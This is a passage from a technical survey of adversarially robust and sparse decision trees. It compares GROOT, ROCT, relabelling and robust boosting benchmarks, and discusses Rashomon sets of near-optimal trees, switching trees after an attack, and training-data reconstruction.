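| Data (records) | Budgets ε | More common label | Ceiling | Ordinary tree | GROOT | ROCT |
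|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes (1,372) | 0.07 / 0.09 / 0.11 | 55.5% | 89 / 78 / 67 | 66.5 / 58.9 / 49.1 | 77.5 / 68.4 / 64.0 | 82.2 / 72.0 / 62.9 |
| Blood donors (748) | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.03 | 76.2% | 94 / 88 / 82 | 68.7 / 64.7 / 62.7 | 72.0 / 72.7 / 76.7 | 74.7 / 76.7 / 76.7 |
| Breast cancer (683) | 0.28 / 0.39 / 0.45 | 65.0% | 91 / 83 / 74 | 9.5 / 7.3 / 7.3 | 86.9 / 81.8 / 77.4 | 86.9 / 81.8 / 77.4 |
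| Cylinder bands (277) | 0.23 / 0.28 / 0.45 | 64.3% | 91 / 82 / 73 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 73.2 / 64.3 / 64.3 | 71.4 / 75.0 / 64.3 |
| Diabetes (768) | 0.05 / 0.07 / 0.09 | 65.1% | 91 / 83 / 74 | 45.5 / 36.4 / 28.6 | 64.9 / 64.9 / 64.9 | 64.9 / 64.9 / 64.9 |
| Haberman (306) | 0.02 / 0.03 / 0.05 | 73.5% | 93 / 87 / 80 | 72.6 / 72.6 / 67.7 | 72.6 / 74.2 / 74.2 | 74.2 / 74.2 / 74.2 |
| Ionosphere (351) | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.36 | 64.1% | 91 / 82 / 73 | 31.0 / 16.9 / 4.2 | 84.5 / 84.5 / 77.5 | 84.5 / 84.5 / 77.5 |
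| Wine quality (6,497) | 0.02 / 0.03 / 0.04 | 63.3% | 91 / 82 / 72 | 60.2 / 54.1 / 47.2 | 68.0 / 66.2 / 65.9 | 67.4 / 66.2 / 65.9 |

Over the 24 combinations of data set and budget, adversarial accuracy averaged 38.8% for ordinary trees, 69.2% for TREANT, 72.6% for GROOT and 73.5% for ROCT. Always predicting the more common label would score about 66%. Ordinary trees did much worse than this baseline under attack, while ROCT, the best of the robust methods, did about eight points better. In 10 of the 24 combinations, ROCT was less than one point above the baseline or fell below it.

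ROCT's lead over GROOT is only 0.9 points. Nearly half of it comes from the cylinder bands dataset at ε = 0.28, where ROCT classified six more of the 56 test records correctly. The results are better evidence for Vos and Verwer's observation that greedy robust training is close to optimal in practice than for a clear advantage of ROCT. The paper doesn't report clean accuracy or the depths that cross-validation chose, so the results don't show how robust training affects clean accuracy or tree size.

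### How much of the gap comes from the size limit?

The ceilings average about 83%, between nine and ten points above ROCT's average, but the gap varies widely. On the ionosphere data, ROCT's test score is above the ceiling at the two larger budgets. This can happen because a ceiling applies to a particular set of records, and a test set of 71 records may contain fewer conflicting pairs than the full data set.

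The largest gap is on the diabetes data at ε = 0.05, where the ceiling is about 91% and ROCT scored 65%. The size limit can explain only part of these 26 points. In their relabelling paper, Vos and Verwer report that an ordinary forest of 100 trees with no depth limit classified 77% of the diabetes records correctly without any attack. Even if no attack could change that forest's predictions, it would still be 14 points below the ceiling.

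Results on training records show the effect of the size limit more clearly, because overfitting doesn't lower them. Vos and Verwer trained trees of depth one to five for two hours each and compared them with the ceiling. In some cases, trees of depth one or two nearly reached it. GROOT's adversarial accuracy was usually within 5% of the best tree's, and about 13% lower in the worst case. Beyond depth two, though, the solver could not prove most of its trees optimal, so greedy training may lose slightly more accuracy than these figures show.

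### Relabelled trees

Vos and Verwer tested relabelling on single trees and ensembles, using ten data sets with one budget each and five-fold cross-validation. Single trees had a maximum depth of five. Forests had 100 trees of unlimited depth, and boosted ensembles had 100 trees of depth five. The table shows adversarial accuracy averaged over the data sets. Always predicting the more common label would average 64%.

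| Training | Single tree | Forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63% | 61% | 56% |
| Ordinary, then relabelled | 75% | 76% | 75% |
| GROOT | 76% | 74% | |
| GROOT, then relabelled | 78% | 80% | |

The last row is the best available estimate of the adversarial accuracy lost to the size limit. Using 100 large trees instead of one readable tree gains only about two points. On the sonar data, the single tree did better, at 61% against 58%. Without robust training, the large ensembles were less robust on average than single trees.

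The average adversarial accuracy of GROOT forests without relabelling depends heavily on the wine data, where Vos and Verwer scored ensembles on only 100 test records. The forest's accuracy there was 38%, compared with 62% for the single tree. Without the wine data, GROOT trees and GROOT forests both average 78%.

Relabelling lowered the clean accuracy of ordinary single trees from 84.5% to 81.7% on average and raised their adversarial accuracy by 12 points. Forests lost about seven points of clean accuracy and boosted trees about six. The small single trees therefore lost the least, although this may not hold for robust training in general. The relabelling paper doesn't give clean accuracy for GROOT.

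Over half of the single trees' loss in clean accuracy comes from one data set, on whether chemicals biodegrade. Clean accuracy on it fell from 82% to 66%, while adversarial accuracy rose from 29% to 66%. The more common label also makes up 66% of the data, so the relabelled trees must have gained those 37 points of adversarial accuracy by predicting that label for almost every chemical.

Vos and Verwer state that relabelling never reduced mean adversarial accuracy for single trees, but in their results the mean for GROOT trees on the ionosphere data fell slightly, from 89.2% to 88.9%. This is possible because relabelling is optimal only for the training records.

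Neither the ROCT comparison nor the relabelling experiments include FPRDT, the greedy method of Guo and colleagues that counts adversarial errors directly, so there are no FPRDT figures to compare with GROOT's on the same splits and budgets.

### Do robust trees need more leaves?

Robustness can require extra depth, as it did for records A, B and C, but the experiments provide little evidence that this is common. The robust trees that Moshkovitz and colleagues tested usually had fewer splits than the CART trees.

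Vos and Verwer give no leaf counts for their relabelled trees, so the typical reduction in size is unknown. The biodegradation trees are an extreme case, because a tree whose leaves all predict the same label is equivalent to a single leaf.

They also grew trees of unlimited size on the diabetes data and compared relabelling with cost-complexity pruning, the standard method of removing splits that add little clean accuracy. Both methods could raise clean and adversarial accuracy above the unpruned tree's. Pruning did better on clean accuracy and relabelling on adversarial accuracy. An unlimited tree is a poor baseline for measuring how much accuracy is lost to sparsity, because some of its leaves lower accuracy even without an attacker.

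### Boosted trees from 2019 to 2025

Much of the early evidence that robustness lowers clean accuracy comes from boosted ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) trained ensembles by minimising an upper bound on their loss under attack. They gradually increased the attack size used in training, for trees of depth four and eight. As it grew, clean accuracy fell on the diabetes data and a set of RNA sequences. On images of shoes, some attack sizes slightly improved clean accuracy.

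With trees of depth four and one fixed budget per data set, robust training lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points on diabetes and 3.5 on RNA. On breast cancer, clean accuracy stayed at 99.3% while adversarial accuracy rose from 19% to 93%. The robust ensembles also had fewer trees, with 9 instead of 18 on diabetes, 36 instead of 150 on RNA, and 46 instead of 78 on breast cancer.

Depth had very different effects with and without robust training. These are the results for diabetes at ε = 0.05:

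| Depth of each tree | Ordinary: clean / adversarial accuracy | Robust: clean / adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% / 55% | 71% / 64% |
| 4 | 77% / 45% | 73% / 64% |
| 8 | 78% / 17% | 73% / 64% |

Extra depth made ordinary ensembles much easier to attack and hardly improved their clean accuracy. Robust ensembles of depth four beat those of depth two on all eight two-class data sets, five of which contain images, but they gained almost nothing from further depth. Increasing the depth from four to eight helped on three data sets and hurt on four.

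Andriushchenko and Hein also trained ensembles of one-split trees and used validation data to decide how many to keep. On the diabetes data, the version that minimises the exact loss under attack kept one, so the final model is a single tree with two leaves. Its adversarial accuracy was 68%, higher than the deeper ensembles achieved. ROCT reached 65% with the same budget, but on a different test set, and the difference is only about five of 154 records.

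Later experiments found smaller losses of clean accuracy. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) compared eight kinds of forest and boosted ensemble on six data sets, repeating each test seven times. They tuned every method for both clean and adversarial accuracy, and allowed different budgets in training and testing. The table shows four of the methods. "Robust forest" uses the worst-case split scores of Chen and colleagues, and "Robust Boost" is Andriushchenko and Hein's method. Each cell gives median clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy and training time in seconds.

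| Data | Test budget ε | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Robust forest | Robust Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine (178 records) | 0.05 | 97% / 86% / 0.08 | 97% / 86% / 0.40 | 95% / 88% / 0.48 | 94% / 83% / 11 |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 92% / 83% / 0.15 | 94% / 92% / 0.53 | 94% / 88% / 0.28 | 92% / 90% / 36 |
| German credit | 0.06 | 73% / 70% / 0.04 | 70% / 69% / 0.57 | 74% / 71% / 0.15 | 73% / 72% / 15 |
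| Adult (income) | 0.0033 | 85% / 84% / 0.27 | 85% / 84% / 0.63 | 85% / 85% / 0.89 | 85% / 85% / 287 |
| Malware | 0.007 | 58% / 41% / 0.62 | 59% / 58% / 3.2 | 60% / 57% / 4.1 | 60% / 60% / 442 |
| Payment fraud | 0.00015 | 77% / 10% / 0.32 | 77% / 76% / 2.5 | 76% / 73% / 2.2 | 78% / 78% / 2,823 |

The clean accuracy of GROOT forests ranged from three points below to two points above that of ordinary forests. This is consistent with the 2019 results, because the budgets were mostly smaller and tuning for both goals favours settings that keep clean accuracy high.

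Some of these robust forests may have done well by rarely predicting the less common label. Gerlach and colleagues warn that this is an easy way for a model to become robust, and they suspect that ordinary boosted trees did this on the fraud data. Their results table has no baseline for always predicting the more common label, so we can't tell how useful a fraud detector with 76% adversarial accuracy is.

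They also define adversarial accuracy as the share of records whose prediction no attack can change, whether or not it is correct. A constant classifier would score 100% by that definition. But they seem to have counted only correct predictions, since adversarial accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy in the 42 results they report.

### Training time and checking time

The time needed to make a single tree robust depends mainly on whether one wants proof that the tree is optimal. Vos found that GROOT trained trees of depth five about 100 times faster than TREANT, but still much more slowly than ordinary training. Part of the slowdown relative to ordinary training is unrelated to robustness, because GROOT was written in Python and the ordinary trees came from an efficient C implementation. Vos and Verwer could relabel a single tree within seconds.

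For ROCT at depth three, the starting point matters most for solving time. One of the MaxSAT solvers found good trees quickly. The integer program took about ten seconds to match it when started from GROOT's tree, and about 1,000 seconds otherwise. All versions eventually reached nearly the same training error, so someone who doesn't need a proof of optimality can stop the solver much earlier.

Ensembles take longer to check than single trees. To find out whether an attacker can change a single tree's prediction, a program only has to go through the tree's leaves. In a forest, one change to the input affects all the trees at once, and the number of combinations to check grows rapidly. Gerlach and colleagues used an integer program for this check and measured times from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds per test set. The time rose steeply, perhaps exponentially, with the depth and number of trees.

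The methods that trained fastest were not the fastest to check. GROOT forests and robust forests took 10 to 100 times longer to check than to train, while Robust Boost took about a tenth as long. TREANT forests took 539 to 2,905 seconds to train on the three smallest data sets and mostly failed to finish within 48 hours on the others.

Checking time also matters during tuning, because each candidate model has to be checked. A small tree saves time here even if it was slow to train, an advantage of sparsity that accuracy tables don't show.

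### The same data under different budgets

Published figures for the same data set can differ widely because the experiments use different budgets. The table combines results from the ROCT and relabelling experiments, both of which tested single trees. The two also used different tree depths and test splits, but the budget is the most likely reason for such large differences.

| Data | Budget ε | Ordinary tree, adversarial accuracy | GROOT tree, adversarial accuracy |
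|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.10 | 87% | 91% |
| Breast cancer | 0.28 | 10% | 87% |
| Breast cancer | 0.45 | 7% | 77% |
| Ionosphere | 0.05 | 69% | 89% |
| Ionosphere | 0.20 | 31% | 85% |
| Ionosphere | 0.36 | 4% | 78% |
| Diabetes | 0.01 | 71% | 68% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 46% | 65% |
| Diabetes | 0.09 | 29% | 65% |

Robust training gains four points on the breast cancer dataset at ε = 0.10 and 77 points at ε = 0.28. It loses three points on the diabetes dataset at the smallest budget.

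Papers choose budgets in different ways. Vos and Verwer criticise earlier work, including their own GROOT paper, for choosing them arbitrarily, and use the ceiling instead. Andriushchenko and Hein reduced two budgets from earlier work to keep robust models' clean error close to that of ordinary models, which makes the loss of clean accuracy from robustness look smaller.

Gerlach and colleagues looked for the attack budget at which an ordinary forest loses 10% of its correct predictions. Their final ordinary forests, which they had tuned separately, lost about 1% on the Adult data and 87% on the fraud data, so even a systematic rule for choosing the budget can produce attacks of very uneven strength.

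Scaling adds to the problem because ε is a fraction of each feature's range. If incomes in a data set run from zero to $10 million, ε = 0.01 lets an attacker add $100,000 to anybody's income. Removing the one person who earns $10 million might shrink that amount to a few thousand dollars. If ages span 70 years, the ε for the Adult data, 0.0033, lets an attacker change an age by about 12 weeks. Gerlach and colleagues also number the categories of features such as occupation, so the distance between two occupations depends on the order in which they are numbered.

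Robustness against one kind of attack may not carry over to another. Vos trained a tree on the diabetes data against an attacker who can only raise feature values. Its adversarial accuracy was 69% against that attacker but 53% against one who can only lower them.

The treatment of time-outs also affects the averages. In the ROCT comparison, if TREANT, GROOT or one of the MaxSAT solvers ran out of time, Vos and Verwer replaced its tree with a constant prediction. They attribute TREANT's low average partly to this rule. But a constant prediction scores better than an ordinary tree under these attacks, so a method that never finished would still have scored about 27 points higher than ordinary training. Gerlach and colleagues instead left out methods that could not finish, so their averages cover different data sets for different methods.

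Most of the data sets in the single-tree comparisons are also small. Seven of the eight in the ROCT comparison have fewer than 1,400 records, and that comparison used only one test split per data set. In the cylinder bands data set, one test record accounts for 1.8 percentage points, twice ROCT's average lead over GROOT.

### Varying size and attack together

Measuring the trade-off between sparsity and robustness directly requires training trees under several size limits at each of several perturbation budgets and reporting clean and adversarial accuracy on new records. None of the benchmarks above does all of this for single trees, although other studies may have.

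Vos and Verwer varied depth, but reported results by depth only as ratios of accuracy on training records. Andriushchenko and Hein trained ensembles at two depths with a range of training budgets, but reported only their clean accuracy. Gerlach and colleagues trained ordinary forests of 25 sizes and looked for the attack budget that produced a given loss of accuracy. On three of the four data sets they plot, deeper forests reached that loss at a smaller budget, which suggests that deeper forests were easier to attack. Gerlach and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with robust forests.

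Vos's thesis has the closest design for single trees. He tested every combination of tree depth, from one to five, and five values of GROOT's ρ setting, from 0 (ordinary training) to 1 (fully robust training). He kept the limits on what the attacker could change fixed, and the attacker could change only records from the malicious class.

On three of his eight data sets, every adversarial accuracy equals the clean accuracy. Elsewhere in the thesis, ordinary trees lost four to ten points under attack on the same data, so these three sets of results are doubtful. The table shows the other five, with clean accuracy followed by adversarial accuracy.

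| Data | Depth 1, ordinary | Depth 1, robust | Depth 5, ordinary | Depth 5, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA sequences | 74.4 / 51.3 | 69.1 / 66.7 | 91.6 / 62.0 | 67.2 / 66.7 |
| Diabetes | 74.0 / 71.4 | 70.1 / 66.2 | 67.5 / 61.0 | 68.8 / 64.9 |
| IJCNN competition | 90.4 / 90.4 | 90.4 / 90.4 | 95.1 / 88.8 | 90.9 / 90.6 |
| Ionosphere | 80.0 / 71.4 | 74.3 / 74.3 | 91.4 / 71.4 | 91.4 / 80.0 |
| Spam | 79.3 / 79.3 | 79.3 / 79.3 | 91.5 / 87.2 | 89.8 / 83.5 |

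On the RNA data, robust training sacrifices more clean accuracy for a smaller gain in adversarial accuracy when trees are deeper. At depth one, it lowers clean accuracy by 5 points and raises adversarial accuracy by 15. At depth five, it lowers clean accuracy by 24 points and raises adversarial accuracy by 5. The loss grows because the ordinary tree is more accurate on clean data when it is deeper, while the robust tree doesn't benefit from the extra depth. The robust tree's adversarial accuracy is 66.7% at every depth, probably because it almost always predicts the more common label.

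The effect of the size limit also varies. On the spam data, limiting trees to one split lowered adversarial accuracy by four points for the robust tree and eight for the ordinary one. The ordinary tree of depth five was also more accurate under attack there than the robust one. On the diabetes data, an ordinary tree with one split was more accurate under attack than either tree of depth five. On the ionosphere data, robust training at depth five raised adversarial accuracy by nine points without lowering clean accuracy, but the test set was so small that nine points is only three records.

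## Choosing a robust or stable tree from many near-optimal ones

All the robust methods in these benchmarks account for the attacker during training or relabelling. A different approach is to train only for accuracy and sparsity, keep every tree that comes close to the best one, then search these for one that withstands attacks or survives retraining. This can work only if the near-optimal trees differ, as the earlier examples of instability suggest they often do.

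### What counts as near-optimal

The near-optimal trees form the Rashomon set. Let obj(*T*) be the training error of a tree *T* plus λ for each leaf, and let *T*\* be the optimal tree. With a tolerance of θ, the set is

$$\{\,T:\ \text{obj}(T)\le \text{obj}(T^*)+\theta\,\}$$

Suppose λ is 0.01 and the optimal tree has four leaves and misclassifies 30% of the training records, so its objective is 0.34. With θ = 0.01, the set contains every tree with an objective of up to 0.35. This includes a two-leaf tree that misclassifies 33% of the records, because having two fewer leaves offsets two of the three percentage points of lost accuracy.

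*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) instead expresses the tolerance as a proportion of the best objective. In this example, a proportion of 3% would give almost the same limit, 0.3502.

These sets can be very large. Hsu and colleagues computed them for six data sets with λ = 0.01 and a limit on depth, and averaged the sizes over five folds:

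| Data | Records | Tolerance θ | Trees in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 48,843 | 0.01 | 595,508 |
| Bank marketing | 45,212 | 0.02 | 1,525,531 |
| Broward County | 7,207 | 0.01 | 846,640 |
| Credit default | 29,987 | 0.01 | 127,601 |
| Diabetes | 45,716 | 0.04 | 99,962 |
| FICO (credit risk) | 9,872 | 0.01 | 300,473 |

Each tolerance was chosen to produce a large set, usually more than 100,000 trees, so the set sizes don't show which data set has the most near-optimal trees. The diabetes data differ from the 768 records used in earlier comparisons.

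Counting trees overstates their variety, because trees that apply the same tests in a different order count separately. Another measure is the share of people whose prediction depends on which tree is used. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports a set of over two million sparse trees in which this share was about 52%.

### Listing a million trees

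Xin and colleagues' algorithm, TreeFARMS, finds the complete set. An ordinary solver discards every partial tree that can't lead to a new best one, but TreeFARMS discards a partial tree only when the lower bound on its objective exceeds the best objective by more than θ. As *Falling Trees* (2026) points out, these bounds depend on the penalty for each leaf. Without a penalty, a tree could have any number of splits that correct no errors and still be in the set. With λ = θ = 0.01, it can have at most one such split.

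The algorithm can store lists of subtrees instead of building each tree separately. Suppose a root split leaves three good subtrees for the left branch, which contribute 0.05, 0.06 and 0.09 to the objective, and three for the right branch, which contribute 0.07, 0.08 and 0.10. Pairing them gives nine trees. If the optimal tree is the one with 0.05 + 0.07 = 0.12, and θ is 0.03, the five pairs with totals up to 0.15 belong to the set. Two lists of three subtrees are enough to represent all five, and longer lists can represent many more trees per subtree.

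*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) introduced SORTD, which lists the trees in order of their objective, best first, and is up to 100 times faster than earlier methods. In the example, it would return the tree with an objective of 0.12 first, then the two with 0.13. A user can stop at any time and keep the best trees so far. This is convenient for someone who puts accuracy first, but a robust tree may come late in the list.

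*Efficient Rashomon Set Approximation for Decision Trees* (2026) describes the memory needed for these computations as immense and proposes an approximation. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) reports scores between 0.977 and 1.000 on eight data sets, with leaf penalties from 0.0025 to 0.02. The scores are probably the share of the complete set that its faster method, PRAXIS, recovers. If so, the loss is small for most purposes, but losing 2% of a million trees would mean 20,000 missing trees, and one of them could be the most robust.

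*Falling Trees* also mentions algorithms that find Rashomon sets of rule lists and of unordered rule sets. The rule-list algorithm builds on CORELS and can be used to look for a robust rule list without a training method designed for robustness.

### Searching the set instead of training for robustness

*The Rashomon Set Has It All* (2025), by Ethan Hsu and three co-authors, tests this approach on sparse trees for high-stakes tabular data, using seven measures of trustworthiness that cover fairness, robustness, stability and privacy. Its main finding is that the Rashomon set "almost always" contains a tree that matches or beats the leading methods designed for each criterion.

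Searching the set has a practical advantage over robust training because TreeFARMS uses the ordinary objective and can therefore treat the two sides of a split separately. A solver can't do this once the objective includes an attacker. The user then measures each tree's adversarial accuracy, which is quick for a single small tree. At a hundredth of a second per tree, checking the 846,640 trees for Broward County would take about two and a half hours. If the list is complete, this finds the most robust tree within the tolerance, at least on the records used.

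The study looked at each criterion separately, so the most robust tree and the fairest tree may be different. Someone who needs both properties has to search for a tree that is good enough on each, and the finding does not guarantee that one exists.

The published figures on robust training suggest when the search should work. Relabelling lowered the clean accuracy of Vos and Verwer's ordinary single trees by only about 1.3 points on average, excluding the data on biodegradable chemicals. If we ignore the number of leaves, that loss is close to the table's tolerances of one to four points.

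The RNA data are a harder case because Vos's robust tree of depth five lost 24 points of clean accuracy on them. A set with a tolerance of a few points can't contain such a tree. It might contain a different tree that is just as robust, but this is less likely when robustness requires a larger loss of clean accuracy.

### Selecting and judging on the same records

Even if the set contains a robust tree, a user may not be able to find it. With hundreds of thousands of candidates, some will do well on any sample by luck. Suppose 1,000 trees all have a true adversarial accuracy of 70%, and we test them on 100 records. If their errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would be about 84%. On 1,000 records, it would be about 75%. Trees in a real Rashomon set make many of the same errors, which reduces this effect, but there are also far more than 1,000 of them, which increases it.

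Selecting the best tree and reporting its score on the same records favours the Rashomon set, because a specialised method usually contributes only one tree or a few to the comparison. Choosing the tree on one set of records and reporting its score on another avoids this bias.

Some results in the later paper by Hsu and colleagues have this problem. In one experiment, they formed groups of up to 200 trees, tested every tree in a group on the same altered records, and reported the group's best score. They found that larger groups were more robust. But the best of 200 scores will usually be higher than the best of ten even if all the trees are equally good, so part of the increase may be due to selection.

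### Switching to another tree after an attack

In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set*, Hsu and colleagues propose keeping the whole set of near-optimal trees. If someone discovers an attack on the tree in use, the institution switches, without retraining, to another tree on which the attack fails. They call this reactive robustness. An institution could also rotate its trees before any attack occurs.

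Let *T*₁ be the attacked tree and *T*₂ its replacement, and let *x*′ be the altered version of a record *x* with label *y*. If both trees give *x*′ the same prediction, they are both right or both wrong. Their error rates can therefore differ only because of altered records on which they disagree:

$$|\,\text{error}(T_2)-\text{error}(T_1)\,|\ \le\ \text{share of altered records with } T_1(x')\neq T_2(x')$$

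If the trees disagree on 10% of the altered records, switching from *T*₁ to *T*₂ can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. With two labels, one of the trees is right wherever they disagree. So if the attack makes *T*₁ misclassify every record, the accuracy of *T*₂ equals the share of records on which they disagree.

The trees have to disagree on altered records, and their disagreement there can differ greatly from their disagreement on real ones. In the earlier example with two blood measurements, the two one-split trees agree on 98% of real patients. If an attacker changes the measurement that the first tree uses, that tree can misclassify every patient, but the second tree still classifies 99% of them correctly because it doesn't use that measurement. Conversely, trees that test "age > 50" and "age > 60" may disagree on many real people and still both be wrong when given the same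 false age.

Hsu and colleagues measured disagreement on unaltered records because it doesn't depend on a particular attack. For each of the six data sets, they attacked the optimal tree with changes of at most 0.1 to any feature and tested the other trees on the same altered records. Trees that disagreed more with the optimal tree tended to do better. The rank correlation was positive on all six data sets and above 0.7 on four.

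It was lower on the Adult and bank data, where some trees that gave the same predictions as the optimal tree on unaltered records still did well under attack. Hsu and colleagues suggest that these two sets lack diversity. Another possibility is that the trees use different features that are correlated in real records, like the two blood measurements.

### Attacks on several trees

The attacker in that experiment targeted a different tree from the one being scored, so the scores are not adversarial accuracies as defined at the start. An attacker who learns about the switch can attack the replacement tree.

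Hsu and colleagues attacked each tree in the set separately on the Broward, credit default and FICO data, flipping at most one yes-or-no feature per record. Every tree but one lost at least 60 percentage points of accuracy. Switching between these trees therefore protects an institution only until the attacker adapts, because the new tree is also vulnerable, though to different changes.

An attacker who has seen several trees could also look for an alteration that makes all of them misclassify a record. Hsu and colleagues took 100 records from each data set, computed the Rashomon set, and picked up to ten trees that differed as much as possible. For each record, they searched exhaustively for an alteration that would make every tree picked so far misclassify it. As the number of trees grew, it became harder to make them all misclassify a record, and the accuracy of the best, average and worst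 trees rose.

This is encouraging, but the attacker had the unusually demanding goal of fooling every tree at once. If an institution uses one of ten trees at random, an alteration that fools nine of them succeeds 90% of the time, even though it fails to fool all ten. Suppose three trees each use a different single feature. No single flip fools all three, but flipping any one of the features fools the tree that uses it, so an attacker succeeds a third of the time with one flip and two-thirds of the time with two. The search also took exponential time, which would hinder an attacker who has many trees to fool but not one who needs to fool only two or three.

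Another option is to let the trees vote. Hsu and colleagues prove that if an attack fools each tree on at most 30% of records, and the trees fail independently, 51 trees bring the chance of a wrong majority down to about 1%. But if the failures have a correlation of 0.1, the bound on that chance never falls below 34%, however many trees vote, which is higher than the 30% for a single tree. A vote of 51 trees is also no longer a model that a loan officer can read.

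### Two findings about the same kind of tree

One paper finds that sparse trees in the Rashomon set match specialised robust methods, and the other finds that nearly all such trees collapse after one flip. Both can be true if the specialised trees also collapse under the same attack, because a tree from the set could then match them and still be fragile.

This explanation has a limit, however, because a tree that always predicts the more common label is right at least half the time under any attack. A tree that has lost 60 points of accuracy is right at most 40% of the time. A specialised method trained against single flips could therefore beat all but one of the trees in that experiment by returning a constant prediction. The trees in the set could match a specialised method there only if that method was trained badly or against a different attack.

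A difference between the attacks is a more likely explanation. Most robust tree learners assume small changes to numerical features. A near-optimal tree may withstand these even if it can't withstand a flip. The size of the attack budget also matters. On the breast cancer data, a near-optimal tree could easily match GROOT at ε = 0.10, where ordinary trees were only four points behind, but to match it at ε = 0.28 it would need to be much better than an ordinary tree.

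A direct test would subject both specialised trees and near-optimal trees to the same single-flip attack, but Hsu and colleagues tested only trees from the Rashomon set.

### What the extra trees reveal about the training data

Publishing a tree reveals something about its training records. The number of leaves limits how much one tree can reveal, but each further tree adds to the total. Suppose every published tree shows how many training records of each label reached each leaf. One tree might show that 30 of 100 people had a prior offence, and another that 12 people under 25 had one. Each count rules out some possible data sets, and enough counts leave only a few.

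Hsu and colleagues measured this with DRAFT, a program that reconstructs the training data of a random forest by solving such constraints. They computed Rashomon sets from 100 training records and gave DRAFT up to 200 trees, repeating this with five samples. The reconstruction became more accurate as they added trees. It was also more accurate for trees chosen to differ from one another than for trees similar to the optimal one. It was most accurate for trees spread evenly through the set, from the most to the least similar to the optimal tree.

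The single smallest tree revealed less information than the single largest, but once more than a few trees were released, the small ones together revealed more than the large ones. Hsu and colleagues suggest that this is because small trees differ more in structure, while large ones repeat much of the same information.

They also propose a rule for deciding how many trees to release. The privacy limit allows the reconstruction error to fall by at most 35% from a baseline, a figure they offer only as an illustration. The second limit is the point at which further trees add little robustness. The lower of the two applies:

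| Data | Privacy limit | Robustness levels off | Trees to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 120 | 12 | 12 |
| FICO | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Broward County | 2 | 7 | 2 |

If the institution released two trees for Broward County, it could switch trees only once. It could keep the other trees secret, as Hsu and colleagues recommend, but it would have to publish each replacement so that people could read the rules that apply to them.

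These figures come from training sets of 100 records, so they don't show how much 200 trees would reveal about 10,000 people. Hsu and colleagues argue that for large data sets, the Rashomon set reveals little about whether any one person is in the data, because changing one record hardly changes the set. But their argument concerns which trees are in the set. An attacker can also use the exact counts in the leaves, which can still change when a single record does.

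### How far the set can move

The claim that the set hardly changes follows from a short proof. Suppose we change *K* of *n* training records:

1. The training error of any tree changes by at most *K*/*n*. Its number of leaves stays the same, so its objective also changes by at most *K*/*n*.
2. A tree that was within θ of the best objective may get worse by *K*/*n*.
3. The best objective may improve by *K*/*n*, possibly because a different tree is now the best.
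4. The tree is therefore within θ + 2*K*/*n* of the new best objective.

If we change 10 of 1,000 records, the tolerance has to widen by 0.02. In the example with a best objective of 0.34, a tree at 0.35 might rise to 0.36 while the best falls to 0.33, which would widen the gap from 0.01 to 0.03.

Xin and colleagues had proved a related result for removing records, with the tolerance expressed as a proportion of the best objective. If we remove 10 of 1,000 records and the best objective was 0.34, the new optimal tree is always in the original set of near-optimal trees when the tolerance is at least 0.02/0.34, or 5.9%.

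Hsu and colleagues also tested how much of the set remains when the data change. On four data sets, with θ = 0.03, they changed between 0.25% and 6% of the records by removing records from one cluster of similar people, duplicating records from another, and flipping the labels of about half the duplicates. They report that more than 80% of the trees remained after a 6% change, and nearly all after a 2% change.

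These figures, including the 80%, must come from the case where the tolerance stayed at 0.03, not from the wider tolerance as stated in the main text. The theorem guarantees that every tree stays in the set when the tolerance widens, and the appendix results match: trees left only when it didn't widen. This makes the result more impressive, because a 6% change would widen the tolerance from 0.03 to 0.15, enough to admit some very poor trees. But the percentage counts only the original trees that stayed, not the new ones that joined.

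A similar theorem covers a change in the population. Every tree within θ/2 of the best in the old population is within θ of the best in the new one if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the populations, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most θ²/8. This limit is very strict. If the share of defendants under 21 rises from 10% to 15% and nothing else changes, the divergence is about 0.011, so θ has to be at least about 0.3. A set with that tolerance can include trees that are hardly better than guessing. The theorem also compares trees only with the best in the new population, so all of them may become less accurate.

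### Why the chosen tree can still change

Even if the set of near-optimal trees is stable, the tree the solver returns can still change, because the solver returns only the tree with the lowest objective value. If the top two trees in a set of a thousand swap ranks, the published tree changes even though the set stays the same.

Large sets make this more likely. With five folds, the Broward trees had about 5,800 training records, so a tolerance of 0.01 amounts to 58 errors. Trees with the same number of leaves can therefore have only about 58 different objective values within the tolerance. Even if the 846,640 trees included every size from one to 32 leaves, an average of more than 450 trees would share each value. Ties are probably less common among the best trees, but changing one or two records is enough to reorder trees that differ by a single error.

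An institution can avoid needless changes by keeping its current tree as long as that tree stays in the set. If a clinic's tree was optimal for 1,000 patient records and the clinic then corrects 10 of them, the old tree's objective is at most 0.02 above the new best. The clinic can then decide whether an improvement of at most 0.02 is worth retraining its physicians. The bound is less useful for large changes, such as the doubling of the data in the experiments of Bertsimas and Digalakis.

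The complete set also shows what might change if some records were removed. Xin and colleagues' theorem implies that a set with a large enough tolerance contains every tree that could become optimal after the removal of any *K* records. So if all its trees have the same root feature, or all predict "no" for a particular person, removing *K* records can't change the optimal tree's root feature or its prediction for that person, respectively. This gives optimal trees the kind of guarantee that Antidote gives greedy ones. In the set of two million trees mentioned above, the guarantee would cover the 48% of people on whom all the trees agree, provided *K* is small enough for the set's tolerance.
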